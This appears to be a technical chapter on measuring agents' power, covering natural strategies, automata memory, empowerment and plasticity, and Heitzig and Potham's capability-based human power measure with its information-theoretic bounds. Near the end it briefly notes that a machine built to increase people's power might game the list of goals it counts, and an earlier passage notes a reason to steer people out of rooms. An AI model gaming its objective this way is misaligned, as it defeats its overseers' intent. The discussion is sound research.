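The size of a strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions. Each condition here is a single symbol, so the size is 5, and no smaller strategy works. A list of three rules can do the same job, but its size is 13, because its first condition is "no ticket and nothing selected and nothing paid and no error".

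An agent has an ability at level $k$ if some strategy of size $k$ or less guarantees the result, whatever anyone else does. The smallest such $k$ measures how demanding the task is. Jamroga and colleagues suggest using it to set the difficulty of a computer game, or to check how well a voting system resists vote-buying. If no strategy of size 50 or less can guarantee that the buyer pays, most voters won't be able to follow the scheme and won't trust it. They support counting symbols by citing experiments in which people's difficulty in learning a concept was often proportional to the length of the shortest logical formula for it.

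A second limit is that the rules can mention only properties named in the model. In one example, a robber enters a bank and reaches one of two states, depending on whether the code is 0 or 1. In each state he has a winning strategy of size 1, "try 0" or "try 1". But the only property named in either state is "inside", so no list of rules can prescribe different actions in the two states, however large $k$ is. He therefore has no winning strategy before he enters, but would have one if the model included a property that distinguished the two states.

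Memory can sometimes make up for the lack of a word that distinguishes two states. Jamroga and colleagues describe a football robot that sees the goalkeeper either stay on the line or come forward. One step later, it has to shoot if the goalkeeper stayed and lob the ball if he came forward, but by then no condition on the current state can distinguish the two cases. A strategy of size 11 scores if its conditions can refer to earlier states, but without such conditions no strategy of any size does. In the standard logic, an agent that always knows the state never needs memory to reach a goal, because its strategy can treat every state differently.

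Deciding whether a simple strategy exists is harder than deciding whether any strategy exists. For the standard logic, a computer can answer the question in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model. The same is true for short rule lists if $k$ is fixed in advance, because the computer can try them all. If $k$ is part of the input, Jamroga and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for a single statement about ability. A computer can check a proposed strategy quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. For statements that combine several abilities, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder still.

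Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2019), in *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information*, found that almost all of these results also hold for agents that are unsure of the state. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the approach to systems with random events, an extension that a measure based on probabilities needs. The basic problem is again NP-complete if the agents do not choose actions at random. In practice, the slow part is the search for a short winning strategy, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026).

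### How much more memory an opponent needs

Requiring a strategy to work against every opposing strategy is demanding when the other players have limits too. Game theorists often model players in repeated games as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. The number of states measures the player's memory.

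Suppose two machines repeatedly show heads or tails. The guesser wins a round if they match, and the hider wins if they don't. If both choose at random, each wins half the time. A guesser with more states might learn the hider's habits and win more often, but Elchanan Ben-Porath proved in 1993 that it needs far more states to do so. In any repeated game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, if both machines grow and the larger one's number of states is only a fixed power of the smaller one's, the average result approaches what each player could secure in a single round.

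We can see why from a hider with $n$ states that picks a random sequence of $n$ heads and tails and repeats it forever. Take any state in which the guesser might begin a pass through the sequence. From there, each guess has an even chance of being right, and the probability of getting more than a share $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ right is at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. If the guesser has $m$ states, the probability that any of them would give it such a good pass is at most

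$$m\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

If the hider has 10,000 states and the guesser has $10^{12}$, or 100 million times as many, the probability that the guesser could ever win more than 55% of a pass is less than one in a billion.

The result changes when the guesser has exponentially more states than the hider. Against a hider that repeats a sequence of 10 moves, the guesser needs 1,023 states to record the first 10 moves, and 10 more states for each of the 1,024 possible sequences to play that sequence back. With these 11,263 states, the guesser wins every round from the eleventh on.

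In a contest of this kind, a player's power therefore can't be judged well from its memory size without knowing the opponent's, and even a large advantage in memory may bring almost no benefit. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that small memories can help both players. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, perfect players always defect, but machines that can't count the rounds can come close to full cooperation because they can't plan to defect only at the end.

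### Influencing and being influenced

The hider ignores everything it observes, and the guesser can win more than half the time only by responding. Abel and colleagues call the influence of observations on an agent's actions its plasticity, and measure it with directed information from observations to actions. Reversing the roles of agent and environment turns plasticity into empowerment, so an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. For a particular agent in a particular environment over the same period, the two quantities have a joint limit:

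$$\text{empowerment} + \text{plasticity} \;\le\; \min\{H(A), H(O)\},$$

where $H(A)$ and $H(O)$ are the entropies of its actions and observations. An agent that can perform only a few different actions therefore has little capacity to divide between influencing the world and responding to it.

The man with the faulty timer can look at the lamp before deciding whether to press the button that flips it. His decision carries at most one bit. If he is equally likely to want the lamp on or off, regardless of what the timer did, someone who knows only what he saw can't predict whether he will press. His plasticity is zero, and his action has one bit of influence on the lamp. If he always wants the lamp on, he presses exactly when he finds it off. His plasticity is then one bit, and his measured influence is zero because the lamp always ends up on.

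Yet he gets what he wants every time, so low influence in this sense doesn't show a lack of power. The inequality describes an agent's actual behaviour, but the maximum over everything he could do with the button is still one bit.

The trade-off also matters only for agents that already use most of their capacity. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi's account of a 2026 talk, reports Abel's point that an agent with little plasticity and little influence can gain more of either without losing any of the other. Abel presented a small experiment in which a learning agent chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. Its plasticity fell as it chose more at random, and reached zero when all its choices were random. In another experiment, agents with more optimistic initial expectations had more influence because they tried both options instead of staying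 with one.

### The strategy that nobody finds

The main objection to a restricted maximum is that the agent may never find the strategy that achieves it. For example, a tourist at the ticket machine who can follow instructions of size 10 has full power to buy a ticket under this measure, because a strategy of size 5 works. But the model names four properties and four actions for the customer, so there are up to 262,144 ways to write a list of four one-word rules and a default. She has little time to try them before her train leaves, and paying too early produces an error. Jamroga and colleagues acknowledge that they limit how sophisticated a strategy can be, not how hard it can be to produce.

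Part of the problem is that the researcher, who knows the machine, chooses the strategy for her. Requiring one strategy to work on many different machines, as bounded optimality does, would exclude a list that suits only this machine. But the gap would remain, because the maximum would then be what she could achieve with the best method of working out how an unfamiliar ticket machine operates, and she may not use that method either.

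A restricted maximum can still show what kind of help she needs. If she fails although a strategy of size 5 exists, the station can put up a sign with five rules. If the shortest strategy had a size of 500, no sign would help, and the station would need a better machine. An unrestricted maximum gives the same score in both cases, so the station can't use it to choose between a sign and a better machine.

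Someone might reply that $\Pi_a$ should contain only the strategies that the agent could find. Which strategies the tourist could find depends on what "could" means. If we count what she could find with an hour of practice or a stranger's help, all five rules stay in the set. But if we count only what she will in fact think of before the train leaves, the set has one member, and the measure gives her actual chance of getting a ticket.

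## Measuring what the agent would in fact achieve

If we consider only the strategy the agent would really follow for each goal, there is nothing to maximise over. We can then replace the maximum with a behaviour model, which describes how the agent would act for each goal it might have, errors included. Heitzig and Potham proposed a measure of this kind in August 2025, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and reworked it a year later in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They wanted an AI system to be able to calculate how much power people have without guessing what those people want.

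### From goals to capabilities

A goal $g$ is a set of states, as before. A person's capability for $g$ in state $s$ is the probability that they would reach $g$ if they pursued it, with a discount for delay:

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in g,\\ 0 & \text{if everything ends in } s \text{ and } s \notin g,\\ \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid s,g) \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, C(s',g) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

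Here $\pi(a \mid s,g)$ is the behaviour model's probability that the person takes action $a$ when pursuing $g$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. The formula is a Bellman recursion, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. It is truncated because it stops as soon as the person reaches the goal. For a perfect agent, the last line would have a maximum over actions instead of an average.

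Suppose a tourist's hotel is two junctions away. At each junction she takes the right street with probability 0.9, and if she takes a wrong one she gives up. With $\gamma = 0.99$, her capability at the second junction is $0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.891$, and at the first it is $0.99 \times 0.9 \times 0.891 \approx 0.79$. If she wants to reach the river instead, which is also two junctions away but visible throughout, she never goes wrong, and her capability at the first junction is $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$.

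Some goals, such as never entering a room, concern the whole course of events. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* points out that these also become sets of states if each state records the history that led to it. But a person can't be certain of having stayed out until the end, so discounting greatly lowers the capability measured for such goals. Over 100 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, someone who is sure to stay out has a capability of only 0.37 for that goal, while someone who can enter at the next step has 0.99 for the goal of entering.

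In the 2026 version, six conditions narrow down the recursion. Capability depends only on how probable each course of events is. It is 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and it is 1 only once they are there, because a goal may become irrelevant while they are on the way. Before that, it depends only on the distribution of capabilities one step later. This dependence is continuous and increasing, and an outcome that two prospects share with equal probability can't affect which of them ranks higher. With these conditions, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, originally about preferences between gambles, leads to

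$$C(s,g) = F\big(\mathbb{E}\, f(C(s',g))\big)$$

for some increasing functions $f$ and $F$.

The six conditions don't determine those functions. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest ones, $f(x) = x$ and $F(y) = \gamma y$, which they call a pragmatic choice. They considered adding stricter conditions, but found these hard to defend for agents who may not be rational. The functions $f(x) = x^2$ and $F(y) = \gamma\sqrt{y}$ also meet all six conditions, but they give a fair coin toss between success and failure a capability of $0.71\gamma$ instead of $0.5\gamma$.

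### Adding up the goals

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals a person might have:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

$\zeta$ (zeta) is the reliability exponent. An agent that can reach any of $k$ goals with certainty, and no others, has a power of $\log_2 k$ bits, so $2^{I(s)}$ is roughly the effective number of goals the agent can reach.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from requirements on how power should depend on the capabilities. They assume that the dependence is continuous and that raising any capability raises power. The other requirements fix the formula piece by piece:

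| Requirement | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Neutrality: it doesn't matter which goal has which capability | Every goal goes through the same function $f$ |
| Independence: a goal with equal capability in two situations can't affect which ranks higher | Power depends on a sum, $\sum f(C)$ |
| Unreachable goals: adding one changes nothing | $f(0) = 0$, however long the list of goals |
| Reliability: moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | $f$ curves upwards |
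| Delay invariance: reducing all capabilities by the same factor never changes a ranking | $f$ is a power, $C^\zeta$, with $\zeta > 1$ |
| Additivity: powers in two unconnected games add up | The logarithm in front of the sum |

Delay invariance excludes many functions that meet the earlier requirements. One is $f(x) = 2^x - 1$, which is 0 at 0 and curves upwards. Under this function, one certain goal is worth 1 and two goals with capability 0.58 are worth 0.99 together, so the single goal ranks higher. If an extra delay halves every capability, the single goal is worth 0.41 and the two goals are worth 0.45, so the ranking reverses. With $C^\zeta$, the same delay multiplies every total by $2^{-\zeta}$, so the ranking stays the same.

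The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. A person who can choose from 2 outcomes in one game and 8 in another has 16 combinations, and $\log_2 16 = 1 + 3$. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham called the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary", because a later step of their calculation transforms power again to combine it across people. Requiring power to add up across games gives the logarithm a firmer basis.

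For limited agents, though, additivity needs an assumption about their errors. Suppose a person plays two games, each with two buttons, only one of which serves her goal. She follows Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 2$. In a single game, she picks the right button with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$. With $\zeta = 2$ and no discount, her power over the two possible outcomes is 0.63 bits, or 1.27 for the two games. But if she treats the pair of buttons as one choice among four combinations, her chance of getting both right is $e^2/(e^2+3) \approx 0.71$, and her power is only 1.02 bits. The additivity requirement covers only people whose choices in the two games are independent. Even then, the sum is exact only without a discount, because a one-step delay is discounted once for a joint goal but twice in the sum of two separate powers.

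### Certain outcomes and coin tosses

The exponent $\zeta$ determines how much a goal counts when the agent may fail to reach it. Suppose one café lets a guest choose soup or salad. Another lets her choose between two cooks, one who tosses a coin between soup and stew and one who tosses a coin between salad and pie. If each dish is a possible goal and we ignore the discount, the first café offers two capabilities of 1, which gives 1 bit for any $\zeta$. At the second café, she goes to the cook who might make the dish she wants, so she has four capabilities of $\tfrac12$. With $\zeta = 1$ these add up to 2, which again gives 1 bit, but with $\zeta = 2$ their squares add up to 1, which gives 0 bits.

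So with $\zeta = 2$, the guest with two cooks has the same power as a guest who always gets soup. That seems too low, since she can at least avoid soup. But someone planning a meal can rely on the first café in a way they can't rely on the second, and a larger exponent gives more weight to this reliability.

At each of Nora's three safes, there are two possible goals, that the door is open after a minute and that it is shut. She can always leave it shut, so her capability for that goal is 1. At the known safe she can also open it, which gives 1 bit. At the secret safe her chance of opening it is 1 in 10,000, so her power is

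$$\log_2\left(1 + 0.0001^\zeta\right),$$

which is about 0.00014 bits for $\zeta = 1$ and 0.000000014 for $\zeta = 2$. At the sum safe she scores the same if she only guesses. If she works out one digit first, her chance is 1 in 1,000, and the figures rise to 0.0014 and 0.0000014 bits.

These figures are correct only if the behaviour model represents what Nora knows. In the main formulas of the 2025 paper, a person's choices depend on the true state of the world, which here includes the code. Under Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 20$, Nora would then open the secret safe almost every time, although nobody had told her the code. An appendix to the paper corrects this by making her choices depend on her observations so far. Every code is then equally promising, and she can only guess. The appendix also averages her success over all the states that fit her observations, so if she tried 4719 on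 a hunch and it happened to be right, she would still score 1 in 10,000.

But this version can't describe a false memory, because the agent remembers every observation and the formula uses the same beliefs to predict her action and to judge whether it succeeds. If Nora started out certain that the code was 4791, the formula would predict that she types 4791 and would count this as opening the door. The 2026 formula uses the real results of her actions, so it correctly gives her a capability of 0 if her memory is false, and it gives her a capability of 1 if her hunch happens to be right.

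### The 2025 behaviour model

The 2025 version includes a specific model of how people choose. With probability $\nu$ a person acts out of habit, following a default policy $\pi^0$, and otherwise thinks and follows Boltzmann choice:

$$\pi(a \mid s,g) = \nu\,\pi^0(a \mid s,g) + (1-\nu)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,g,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,g,b)}} .$$

$Q(s,g,a)$ is how likely the person thinks they are to reach the goal if they take action $a$, with a discount for delay.

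Habit works differently here than in Ortega and Braun's theory, where thinking can overcome any habit if $\beta$ is high enough. The commuter's habits get him to work on time with probability 0.56, and he would arrive on time with probability 0.9 if he always took the train. If he acts out of habit on one morning in five, his chance of being on time can't exceed $0.2 \times 0.56 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.83$, however well he thinks on the other mornings.

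The values of $\nu$ and $\beta$ may vary with the situation and the goal. If a person thinks less clearly in a noisy room, $\beta$ is lower there, so a machine whose goal is to increase their power has a reason to keep them out of the room.

To estimate $Q$, the person needs expectations about everyone else. The 2025 model uses

$$Q(s,g,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \mu}\; \min_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathbf{1}(s' \in g) + \gamma V(s',g)\big],$$

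where $a'$ stands for the actions of other people, $r$ for an action of the machine, $\mathbf{1}(s' \in g)$ for 1 if the next state fulfils the goal and 0 otherwise, and $V$ for the person's estimate of their later chances.

The beliefs $\mu$ about other people are fixed and may be wrong. Game theorists often assume instead that each player correctly predicts how the others will act. Suppose a man in a hurry can cross a busy road or use a footbridge. He expects drivers to stop for him and thinks he has a 90% chance of getting across the road in time. In fact they stop so rarely that his chance is 50%. The footbridge would give him 80%. If he otherwise chooses perfectly, he crosses the road, and his capability is 0.5. The model uses his beliefs to predict what he does and the drivers' real behaviour to calculate what happens.

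False beliefs can also raise capability. In an example from an appendix to the 2025 paper, two people can each cooperate or defect. If both defect, each has a 1/6 chance of reaching their goal. If only one defects, the defector is sure to succeed and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance. A person who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, since 1/3 is better than 1/6. So if each wrongly expects the other to defect, both cooperate and each has a 3/4 chance. With correct beliefs, one would cooperate and the other defect, with chances of 1/3 and 1 respectively.

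The minimum over $r$ means the person expects the machine to do the worst thing it has not ruled out in advance. Heitzig and Potham write that this assumption is "not for realism". It gives the machine a reason to make binding commitments, since people can rely on those commitments and reach more of their goals. But the assumption can make the model's predictions wrong. Suppose a lift has always taken a woman to the right floor, but could do otherwise. She has a 99% chance of arriving on time by lift and a 70% chance by the stairs. The model predicts that she takes the stairs, which gives her a capability of 0.7, although she takes the lift every day.

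The fixed beliefs and the pessimism also simplify the calculation, because they let the machine work out how each person would behave before it decides what to do itself. Otherwise its plans and people's behaviour would each depend on the other, and there might be several consistent answers.

Even for one person acting alone, the equations can have more than one solution. An appendix to the 2025 paper gives an example in which a person's confidence or pessimism about their own later choices is self-fulfilling. Similarly, suppose a novelist sends her book to a new publisher each week, with a 1% chance of acceptance, until she succeeds or gives up for good. She follows Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 10$, without habits or a discount. If she expects to keep trying, another attempt is worth almost 1, so she almost never gives up, and her capability is about 0.995. If she expects to give up soon,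 another attempt is worth only about 0.02, so she has a 44% chance of giving up each week, as she expected, and her capability is 0.012. There is also a third solution between these two.

The 2026 version avoids this by assuming that events end and that no state recurs. If the novelist has a final week, we can work backwards from it and get a single answer. But that answer is the pessimistic one, about 0.012, even if the final week is 1,000 weeks away. Someone who sent the book out every week for that long would almost certainly succeed.

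### Any behaviour model will do

In 2026, Heitzig and Potham moved the mixture of habit and Boltzmann choice to an appendix as an example. The main formulas work with any behaviour model, including one in which people learn from the machine's past actions, so the woman can trust the lift because it has always worked.

This makes the measure very general. If we insert the best possible policy for each goal, we get the power of a perfect agent. If we insert the best policy a person could run, we get a restricted maximum for each goal. If we insert what the person would actually do, we get what they would achieve. The requirements behind the formula hold in all these cases, so we can't use them to decide which behaviour model is right for a given person.

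If the model of an agent's behaviour is wrong, the measure of its capability will be wrong too. If the tourist were modelled as taking the right street 99% of the time instead of 90%, her capability for reaching the hotel would be calculated as 0.96 instead of 0.79. *Goal Revelation* acknowledges that its results, which use the same measure, apply to real people only as far as the model of them is accurate.

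The modeller also has to decide what pursuing a goal involves. For example, the man who needs $200 can get it only through a coin toss that might lose him $100. His capability is 0.5 if pursuing the goal means putting it above his dislike of losses, and 0 if it doesn't. The 2026 formulas allow either answer.

### Satisficers, biased agents and specialists

In Heitzig and Potham's worked examples, people follow Boltzmann choice, make errors at a fixed rate, or choose perfectly. Other theories of bounded rationality describe people who fail in different ways.

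The house seller with three daily offers between $10,000 and $20,000 has a capability of 0.488 for getting at least $18,000, provided that he refuses everything lower until the last day. If he goes on accepting anything from $15,000 up, as he usually does, it falls to

$$0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5^2 \times 0.2 = 0.35 .$$

A behaviour model for a satisficer therefore has to say how his aspirations would change with each goal.

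A satisficer's search order matters even more. Suppose a cook has 20 unlabelled tins, each containing a different spice, and time to open five. If she always opens the same five, she finds each of those spices with probability 1 and the others with probability 0. If she opens tins in random order, she finds each spice with probability 0.25. Either way she finds a quarter of the spices on average, so with $\zeta = 1$ she has 2.32 bits of power. But with $\zeta = 2$, the fixed order still gives 2.32 bits, while the random order gives only $\log_2(20 \times 0.25^2) \approx 0.32$ bits.

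With Boltzmann choice at $\beta \approx 1.85$, the cook would also find each spice with probability 0.25. So if she searched in a fixed order, but we knew only her average success and assumed Boltzmann choice, we would underestimate her power by 2 bits.

Systematic biases are harder for Boltzmann choice to represent. It never makes a worse action more likely than a better one, so at any single decision it does at least as well as choosing at random. If the man who hates losses followed it, he would take the coin toss at least half the time, which would give him a capability of at least 0.25. But he always refuses, so his capability is 0.

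The 2025 model could record his refusal as a habit, but we can't predict from a habit of refusing this bet what he would do if the prize were $300. Since 2026, a modeller can use prospect theory instead, which predicts that he would accept the bet with the $300 prize if he weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. The measure can therefore account for an agent's bias if someone has a good theory of it.

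Some agents are skilled only at the goals they usually have. Suppose a songbook contains 100 pieces. One pianist plays eight of them perfectly and can't play the rest. Another sight-reads, and has a 25% chance of playing any of the 100 without a mistake. If each piece is a possible goal, the first pianist has 3 bits of power for any $\zeta$. The sight-reader has 4.64 bits for $\zeta = 1$ but only 2.64 for $\zeta = 2$. The first pianist ranks higher when $\zeta$ is above about 1.82.

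If audiences only ever ask for the eight pieces that the first pianist knows, 3 bits may seem too low, because she never disappoints anyone. Heitzig and Potham suggest one could weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it. She would then score as high as a virtuoso who can play the whole book, because all the weight would be on those eight pieces. But such weights would also raise the measured power of a prisoner who had stopped wanting anything outside his cell. Equal weights avoid this and don't require knowing what people want, which Heitzig and Potham think is hard to learn and liable to change.

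An agent's power also depends on the time available. Suppose that with 30 days of practice the first pianist could play any other piece with probability 0.9, and that $\gamma = 0.99$ per day. Her capability for each of the other 92 pieces is then $0.9 \times 0.99^{30} \approx 0.67$, and with $\zeta = 2$ her power rises from 3 to 5.6 bits. A behaviour model that described only how she plays today would leave out this increase.

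### Who draws up the list of goals

The measure counts goals, so it depends on how finely we divide them. A tenant who can go to the kitchen or the garden has 1 bit of power. If we split the garden into seven goals, one for each flower bed, she has eight goals and 3 bits. Her neighbour has a kitchen and a workshop with four benches. He has more power than she does if we count each bench but treat the garden as one place, and less if we count each flower bed but treat the workshop as one place.

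Neutrality makes this problem worse because it weights every item on the list equally. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham suggested dividing all possible outcomes into goals that don't overlap. This prevents double counting but doesn't determine how fine the division should be. They considered making every state a goal but rejected this as too specific for complex environments, and noted that such a measure would not behave well when someone adds detail to the model of the world.

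The tenant example shows why. Suppose each state also records whether it is raining. She can't control the rain, which has probability one half. The goals are now "kitchen, raining", "kitchen, dry", "garden, raining" and "garden, dry". She can reach each with probability one half, so she is in the same position as the guest with two cooks. With $\zeta = 2$, her power falls from 1 bit to 0, though her situation hasn't changed. More generally, if an irrelevant detail with $n$ equally likely values splits every outcome, power falls by $(\zeta - 1)\log_2 n$ bits. Rankings stay the same if the same detail splits the outcomes in every situation being compared, but they can change if the model is more detailed in some situations than in others.

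All the same, an appendix to the 2026 version returns to single states as a way to avoid a biased or manipulated list of goals. If no two routes lead to the same state, every state can be a goal, and individual power follows from

$$2^{I(s)} = 1 + \gamma^\zeta \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s, \pi(s,s'))^\zeta\, 2^{I(s')} .$$

The 1 stands for the current state, which the person has already reached. The formula is quick to calculate, since it needs no separate sum over distant goals. But someone still has to decide how much detail the states contain.

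The shortcut also assumes that a person who wants to reach a distant state always aims for the right next step. In the formula, $\pi(s,s')$ describes how she acts when she wants $s'$ to come next, so it can account for mistakes in carrying out a step but not for a failure to see which step to take. A beginner at chess can make any legal move he chooses, so the formula gives him the same power as a grandmaster playing the same opponent, even though he doesn't see which moves to make.

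Some conclusions may hold even if the weights change. In the 2025 paper, the world has a number of independent yes-or-no features, and a goal may specify one or many of them. A person can pay one unit of money to settle a feature, and a coin toss settles each of the others. A machine that divides money between two people should then split it equally, whether all goals have equal weight, goals that specify fewer features have more, or goals that specify more features have much more. But the example treats both people alike, so an equal split is a natural result, and it provides little evidence about cases where one person's goals are on the list and another's are missing.

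Even if the list of goals is reasonable at the start, a machine meant to increase people's power might find it easier to change the list than to do so. *Goal Revelation* mentions a companion manuscript on how such a machine could game the choice of its own set of goals.

### How much reliability is worth

The requirements imply that $\zeta$ is greater than 1 but do not fix its value. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, mainly because of a symmetry. Suppose there are $k$ possible outcomes and each is a goal. Someone who can bring about any of them for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits. Someone who can't affect a purely random outcome has $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$ bits. When $\zeta = 2$, the second score is the negative of the first. If the same outcome always occurs whatever the person does, the score is 0. Heitzig and Potham suggest that nature has all the power in the random case and that nobody has any in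 the fixed case.

This reply is not very convincing if we want to measure the person. With eight outcomes and $\zeta = 2$, she scores −3 bits when a lottery decides the outcome and 0 bits when the outcome is fixed, although she has no influence in either case. With $\zeta = 1$, she scores 0 bits in both. *Goal Revelation* allows $\zeta = 1$, but this gives up the preference for reliability. The sum of capabilities is then the number of goals multiplied by the person's average chance of success.

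With $\zeta = 2$ and no discount, $C^\zeta$ is the chance of succeeding in both of two independent attempts at the same goal. This may suit a surgeon or a pilot better than a novelist, who needs only one publisher to accept a book. One way to choose $\zeta$ is to ask how many goals with a 10% chance of success would be worth as much as one goal that is certain to be achieved. If the answer is 10, $\zeta$ should be 1, and if it is 100, $\zeta$ should be 2.

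## How goal attainment and channel capacity come apart

Setting $\zeta$ to 1 makes individual power easy to compare with empowerment. Both are then logarithms in bits, and with $k$ possible outcomes neither can exceed $\log_2 k$. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves which is larger in the simplest case. The agent acts once, each outcome is a goal, and the agent always picks the action most likely to produce the outcome it wants. Ignoring the discount, its power is

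$$I = \log_2 \sum_{s'} \max_a \Pr(s' \mid a),$$

and this is never lower than its empowerment.

To see why, call the sum $Z$. Dividing each maximum by $Z$ gives a probability distribution $q$ over outcomes, and no action makes any outcome more than $Z$ times as likely as $q$ does. Measured in bits, the divergence of an action's outcomes $p_a$ from $q$ is therefore at most $\log_2 Z$. If the agent mixes its actions with probabilities $p(a)$, and $\bar p$ is the resulting mixture of outcomes, then

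$$I(A;S') = \sum_a p(a)\,D(p_a \,\|\, q) - D(\bar p \,\|\, q) \le \log_2 Z .$$

Suppose the woman who wants a lamp on or off has a steady hand, but faulty wiring reverses the lamp one time in ten. She gets what she wants with probability 0.9, so her individual power is $\log_2(0.9 + 0.9) \approx 0.85$ bits, while her empowerment is 0.53 bits. Now suppose the wiring is sound, but her hand slips one time in ten. Her probability of success is still 0.9, so her individual power is still 0.85 bits. But the lamp now always follows the lever, so her empowerment, measured from the lever, is 1 bit. The inequality fails because her slips reduce her individual power, which is now less than her empowerment, but don't affect her empowerment.

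With a larger $\zeta$, the inequality can fail even for a perfect agent. If the lamp comes on at random whatever she does, her empowerment is 0, but with $\zeta = 2$ her individual power is −1 bit. Heitzig and Potham therefore use a reduced version of empowerment for this comparison:

$$\max_{p(a)} \big( I(A;S') - (\zeta - 1)\,H(S' \mid A) \big).$$

Channel capacity subtracts the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. With $\zeta = 2$, faulty wiring and a steady hand, it is 0.06 bits, while individual power is 0.70. Similar inequalities are conjectured to hold when the agent acts more than once.

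### The same formula in the theory of secrecy

The perfect agent's power at $\zeta = 1$ is a quantity that information theorists call maximal leakage. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, asked how much an eavesdropper learns about private information $X$ from something observable $Y$, such as the timing of keystrokes. They compared the eavesdropper's chance of guessing a secret after seeing $Y$ with the chance beforehand, and took the logarithm of the ratio for whichever secret related to $X$ makes it largest. They proved that this equals

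$$\log_2 \sum_y \max_x \Pr(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ ranges over all values with nonzero probability. If $X$ is the action and $Y$ the outcome, the two formulas are identical. In the example with faulty wiring, someone who sees only the lamp can guess the lever's position correctly 90% of the time instead of 50%. That is 1.8 times as often, and $\log_2 1.8 \approx 0.85$.

Information theorists already knew that maximal leakage is at least as large as mutual information. Issa and colleagues add that it can be larger by an arbitrarily large factor. If the wiring reverses the lamp 49% of the time, the leakage is about 0.029 bits and the capacity about 0.0003, a hundredth as much. They explain that capacity counts only messages that a receiver can recover reliably, while leakage counts any advantage in guessing.

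The gap can be much larger when there are many goals. Suppose a machine in the warehouse with 1,024 items brings the item ordered 1% of the time, and a random other item the rest of the time. A perfect agent using it has a capability of 0.01 for each item, which gives $\log_2 10.24 \approx 3.36$ bits of power at $\zeta = 1$. The capacity is only 0.02 bits. The power at $\zeta = 1$ equals the maximal leakage here, which *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) describes as a conservative, worst-case measure. It is conservative for someone protecting a secret, who should assume that the eavesdropper wants to know whatever leaks most. It is generous as a measure of power, since hardly anyone would rely on this machine. With $\zeta = 2$, the agent's power is −3.29 bits.

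### Goal revelation

Neither empowerment nor individual power describes how much an agent's goal actually affects events. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, which Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Heitzig published in November 2026, puts a third quantity between them. Let $G$ be the goal, drawn from $N$ candidates, and let $\xi$ be the trajectory, the sequence of states that follows from $s$. Goal revelation is

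$$I(G;\xi \mid s) = H(G \mid s) - H(G \mid \xi, s),$$

the number of bits that an observer of the trajectory learns, on average, about which goal the person was pursuing. The woman whose hand slips one time in ten has a goal revelation of 0.53 bits, the information that her intention shares with the lamp.

Goal revelation is zero if the person acts the same way whatever she wants, and it can't exceed $\log_2 N$ when there are $N$ equally likely goals. It can fall short of this limit because different goals lead to the same behaviour, or because different behaviours produce trajectories that look alike. The warehouse picker whose slips have room for five binary digits has the first problem. He has only 32 ways to act on 1,024 possible orders, so what he fetches can reveal at most 5 of the 10 bits.

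### A chain of four quantities

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(s).$$

The first quantity is a lower bound calculated from individual power. The third is the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory, and the last is her closed-loop empowerment.

The first inequality comes from an observer who guesses the goal by looking at what the person attained. Suppose all the goals are equally likely, none is attained at the start, and no trajectory attains two of them. If reaching one target could lead on to another, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only the first. The guess is then right at least as often as the person succeeds. Let $c = 2^{I(s)}/N$, the average of $C^\zeta$ over the goals. Because a capability is at most 1, raising it to the power $\zeta$ can't increase it, and discounting only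 lowers it, so the observer is right with probability at least $c$. Fano's inequality limits how uncertain someone can be about a quantity that they usually guess correctly. The calculation of the picker's best hit rate used the same limit. Here it gives

$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(c)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $c$. If $c$ is below $1/N$, the success rate of a random guess, the floor is zero.

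The second inequality is Massey's converse for channels with feedback. The goal can influence the world only through the person's actions, so the trajectory can't reveal more about the goal than the actions put into it. The usual proof of such a claim doesn't work when actions respond to events. Suppose a man hopes for heads or tails, sees a coin land, and says "yes" or "no". The coin reveals nothing about his hope. But once we know that he said "yes", the coin reveals it completely, so his action doesn't separate his goal from the outcome as the usual proof requires. Directed information avoids the problem, and the proof yields an exact equation:

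$$I(A \to \xi \mid s) = I(G;\xi \mid s) + I(A \to \xi \mid G, s).$$

The last term is influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as the effects of random errors. It is zero if the person never acts at random.

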